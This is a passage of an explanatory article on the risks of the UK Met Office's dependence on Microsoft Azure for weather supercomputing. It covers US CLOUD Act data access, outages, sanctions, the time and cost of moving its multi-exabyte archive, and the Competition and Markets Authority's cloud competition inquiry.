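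## What does the UK risk by relying on Microsoft?

The biggest risk probably comes when the contract ends in July 2032. By then the Met Office will have no supercomputer of its own, and several exabytes of its data will be in Microsoft's storage. American legal powers and failures in Azure are smaller risks, because the service mostly runs weather models on dedicated machines.

### Can American authorities demand the data?

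US authorities can obtain the Met Office's data from Microsoft in a criminal investigation, even though the data is kept in the south of England. Microsoft is an American company, and the US Congress's *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires cloud providers to hand over customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

Microsoft had fought an American warrant in court over emails it stored in Ireland. The Supreme Court was about to decide whether such a warrant could reach data abroad when Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. To get a warrant for the contents of communications, investigators still need probable cause to believe that the communications contain evidence of a crime.

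The Met Office keeps very little on Azure that could be evidence of a crime, and it already gives away two years of its global forecasts. Defence work is more sensitive, because a request for detailed forecasts of one stretch of sea could reveal where a ship is going. It is not public whether such requests pass through Microsoft's machines.

The Act also allows agreements with other countries, and the UK has had one since 2022. The US Department of Justice explains that each side must remove legal barriers that would stop its companies from obeying the other's orders, so British police can also go directly to American companies. American orders under the agreement may not deliberately target people in the UK, but American authorities can still use an ordinary warrant outside the agreement.

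### What do "sovereign" options prevent?

Computer Weekly reports that all the Met Office's operational data centres are understood to be in the UK, and that Microsoft sells "sovereign" versions of its cloud that range from fully connected to fully disconnected. Having data centres in the UK means that British law applies to the buildings and the people in them, and that a cut undersea cable won't separate forecasters from their computer, but it doesn't block a demand for data under the US CLOUD Act.

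Encryption helps if only the customer has the keys, because any data Microsoft handed over would then be unreadable. This would suit the archive, but it is less useful for the forecasts because processors generally need unencrypted data to run calculations.

A disconnected system offers more protection. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that customers outside the US can shelter data from the exclusive reach of American law by changing how their cloud is managed. If Microsoft's staff cannot get into a system, it is harder to argue that Microsoft controls the data in it. But then somebody else has to run the system, and the Met Office would lose the remote monitoring that Microsoft presents as a main benefit. The Met Office's service is fully managed and closely tied to Azure, so it is presumably near the connected end of the range.

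### Could the US government cut off the service?

US sanctions can stop a service, because they forbid American companies to deal with listed people or organisations. The CLOUD Act does not give anyone that power, as it deals with disclosure of data. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US put him under sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

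American sanctions against the Met Office are very unlikely, partly because it is NATO's lead forecaster. But they would do much more damage than a demand for data, because the UK would lose its own forecasts within hours. Owning a supercomputer would only partly protect against this. The Met Office's old Crays were also American, so sanctions could have cut off spare parts and support, but the machines would have kept running for a while.

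### What if Azure fails?

On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, a worldwide Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to websites and apps. Many of them, including the websites of Heathrow airport and the bank NatWest, were unreachable or slow for about eight hours, until Microsoft restored an earlier configuration.

The Met Office reported 100% availability for critical workloads in the year of the outage, so by its own figures the most important forecasts kept running. Those figures don't show whether any customers had trouble collecting the results.

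The four quadrants can solve the equations of the atmosphere without Front Door, but they need other services to receive observations and deliver forecasts. Microsoft has not published how many of these the quadrants share with the rest of Azure. If they share all of them, these are the likely effects of a failure:

| What fails | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| One quadrant | Forecasts move to another; research jobs wait |
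| Login service | Running jobs continue, but new ones may not start |
| Network into the data centres | Forecasts start without the latest observations |
| Archive storage | Research stops; forecasts continue if they have recent data elsewhere |
| Web traffic service, as in October 2025 | Forecasts finish on time, but websites and apps may not show them |

A login failure worries engineers more than a broken quadrant because it could affect both sites at once. One precaution is to give the forecasting system its own accounts that work without the wider cloud. The risk of a login failure is also a reason to want a less connected version of Azure, separate from any concerns about American law.

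### Does using Amazon as well make the service safer?

The Met Office uses Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's to deliver its data. Having two suppliers makes a service more reliable only if either can do the other's job. If a forecast has to pass through both, a failure at either one stops it. If each were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, a customer who needed both would be without forecasts for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one supplier. If either could do the whole job, the customer would be without forecasts for about 30 seconds a year.

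Amazon had its own large outage nine days before Microsoft's, when a fault at its data centres in Virginia disrupted websites in many countries.

In an emergency, the Met Office might be able to run its main global forecast on processors rented from Amazon, since Maxar already runs a forecast of similar size there. But the Met Office would have to adapt the code, arrange a supply of observations and rehearse the switch long beforehand, and it has not announced a plan to do so. It could also use ECMWF's forecasts, which it already receives, but it would then lose the detail of its own UK model.

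Amazon is more useful as an alternative for the next contract, because the Met Office already has staff who know Amazon's cloud and Microsoft is aware of this.

### Who will know enough to judge the supplier?

Penny Endersby, the Met Office's chief executive, says that running a supercomputer is "now a job for specialists". According to the Met Office, its chief information officer, Charles Ewen, told a London event that engineers find it hard to let go of work they are proud of, but that "you just can't do it all". When he joined, the organisation was still writing its own database software, which he described to ITPro as "an odd thing to be doing".

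The Met Office already relied on manufacturers to supply and support its computers before it moved to Microsoft. It has mainly given up housing, powering and operating them. It still writes the weather model and adapts it to each new machine.

But the Met Office still needs enough technical expertise to tell when the service is performing badly. If a global forecast that normally takes 58 minutes starts to take 65, the cause could be a change in the Met Office's code or congestion in Microsoft's network. If Met Office staff can't find the cause themselves, they have to accept Microsoft's explanation, even though Microsoft may lose money if it is at fault. Staff also need this expertise to test Generation 2 and write the requirements for its successor. The dispute over "architecturally equivalent" showed how expensive an unclear requirement can be, even when the Met Office was still running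 its own supercomputers.

Working closely with a supplier can make it harder to judge that supplier independently. At the same event, Holly Ellis of Amazon said approvingly of her team that "it's hard to distinguish between who is AWS and who's Met Office". This closeness probably helps with everyday work, but in a dispute over a bill or a missed target, the Met Office needs experts who are clearly its own.

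The Met Office has been training staff in other skills. Welsch reports that more than 100 people have taken a basic course in machine learning and about 20 have taken a master's degree. Those courses will help the Met Office judge AI models, but not whether a supplier's cooling or network is good enough. Adapting the code for Generation 2 should keep its knowledge of hardware fairly current, but its experience of running a data centre will be at least seven years old by 2032.

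### How long would it take to move the data?

The archive should hold about 1.5 exabytes by 2027 and 4 by 2032, according to Lawrence. A fast long-distance link carries 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, moving one exabyte, or eight billion gigabits, would take about two and a half years, even if the link never stopped or slowed.

| | 1.5 exabytes (2027) | 4 exabytes (2032) |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 3.8 years | 10.1 years |
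| Ten links | 4.6 months | 1 year |
| Links needed to finish in 180 days | 8 | 21 |

A single link can carry only 1.1 petabytes a day, and the archive is planned to grow by 1.4 petabytes a day, so the link would never catch up while that growth continued.

Sending tapes by lorry would still be slow, because the data would first have to be copied onto them. Four exabytes would fill about 133,000 tapes of 30 terabytes each. A fast tape drive writes 400 megabytes per second, so 100 drives running day and night would need more than three years to fill them.

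The Met Office could shorten the move by renting more links, or by deleting simulations that would be cheaper to run again than to transfer. It could also start early by sending a second copy of each day's new output somewhere else, though it would pay to store that output twice. Or it could leave the old data with Microsoft for a few years after the contract ends and move it gradually.

The Met Office could move its forecasting away from Microsoft much sooner than its archive, because forecasts need only recent data. The old Cray's entire working storage was 24 petabytes, which one link could move in about three weeks. The archive's size therefore makes leaving Microsoft much harder for researchers than for forecasters.

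Some of the original design choices make it easier to leave Microsoft. The archive kept its old commands, so scientists' programs don't depend on Azure's commands, and another supplier could build a system that accepts the same ones. HPE sells Cray EX machines to many customers, so the weather model could run on similar hardware elsewhere. Work that relies on other Azure services would be harder to move.

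The Met Office and the government have published the length of the contract and the option to extend it by two years, but apparently not what happens when it ends. Large government service contracts normally require the supplier to keep an exit plan and help with a handover, so this one probably does too. The important details are how long Microsoft must help, whether the Met Office could keep using the machines if a replacement was late, and what it would pay to move the archive.

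### What did the competition inquiry find?

Cloud companies usually charge customers "egress fees" to move data out. At 5 US cents per gigabyte, roughly a list price for large volumes, moving 4 exabytes would cost $200 million. The Met Office may have negotiated better terms. Egress fees were one of the main subjects of an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator.

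The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in cloud services "is not working well". ITPro's *'Misses the mark': Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* says that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the UK market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and that only about 1% of customers changed supplier each year. The CMA blamed the low switching rate on egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and on technical differences between clouds. It also found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges its own Azure customers.

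Both companies rejected the findings. Microsoft said the market had "never been so dynamic and competitive" and complained that the recommendations left out Google, which is growing fast. Amazon said the CMA had disregarded clear evidence of competition and risked making the UK "a global outlier". The low rate of switching does not show who is right, because satisfied customers also stay. But many customers thought the costs of switching outweighed the benefits, which supports the CMA's explanation.

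The inquiry group recommended that the CMA investigate whether to give both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to do this for the time being. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out what the companies offered voluntarily:

- no egress fees for UK customers who are switching, for at least 180 days
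- lower fees for customers who use several clouds together
- direct connections between the companies' data centres

The free period matters to the Met Office only if its specially negotiated contract qualifies. Even then, one 100-gigabit link could move only about 5% of the 2032 archive in 180 days, so the Met Office would need the 21 links in the table or a longer free period.

Opinions differ on whether voluntary steps are enough. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. But in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), the law firm Macfarlanes points out that without a formal designation there is no statutory framework for monitoring or enforcing the promises. That is a fair criticism, though Microsoft also agreed to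 write free switching into its UK contracts, which customers can enforce themselves. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue that abolishing the fees does little for competition. The Met Office's case partly supports them, because transfers would be slow even if they were free.

By October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their switching fees and begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals' (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds, and did not rule out a full investigation. On 19 November it started collecting evidence from software developers (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

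The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software such as Windows and Office, and has until 13 February 2027 to decide (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). Microsoft disagrees. A designation would have little direct effect on the forecasts, because Cray supercomputers run Linux, not Windows.

The Met Office has even less choice than the ordinary cloud customers the CMA studied, as it received only one compliant final bid in its last competition. NOAA's choice of Google suggests that Google might bid in the next one. The CMA leaves it to the government to decide how far Britain should depend on foreign technology.

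### Would owning the machines be safer?

Owning a supercomputer also means depending on somebody, as the Met Office found when the maker of its ETA-10 closed. The two arrangements fail in different ways:

| Problem | Owned machines in Exeter | Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier goes out of business | Machines run until parts and support are a problem | Service could stop unless somebody takes it over |
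| A site loses power for days | Could stop both operational machines | The other site has two quadrants |
| American investigators want data | They generally have to go through British authorities | They can also order Microsoft to provide it |
| A replacement is late | Keep the old machines running | Depends on the contract and Microsoft |

Microsoft is much less likely to go out of business than a small computer maker. Its two sites also give better protection against power failures, which are more likely than sanctions or the company's collapse. The service is probably the safer choice for everyday reliability.

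Owning a supercomputer is safer than renting one when its replacement is late. When Generation 1 was delayed by 34 months, the Met Office could keep using its own Crays. In 2032 it will have no supercomputers of its own, and its option to extend the contract covers only 24 months, 10 fewer than that delay.

The government could reduce this risk by starting work on a successor early. The last replacement took seven years and four months from the start of the programme to the first operational forecasts. At that pace, work on a successor due in July 2032 would have needed to start in March 2025, two months before the current service produced its first operational forecast. Even with the full extension, it would have to start by March 2027.
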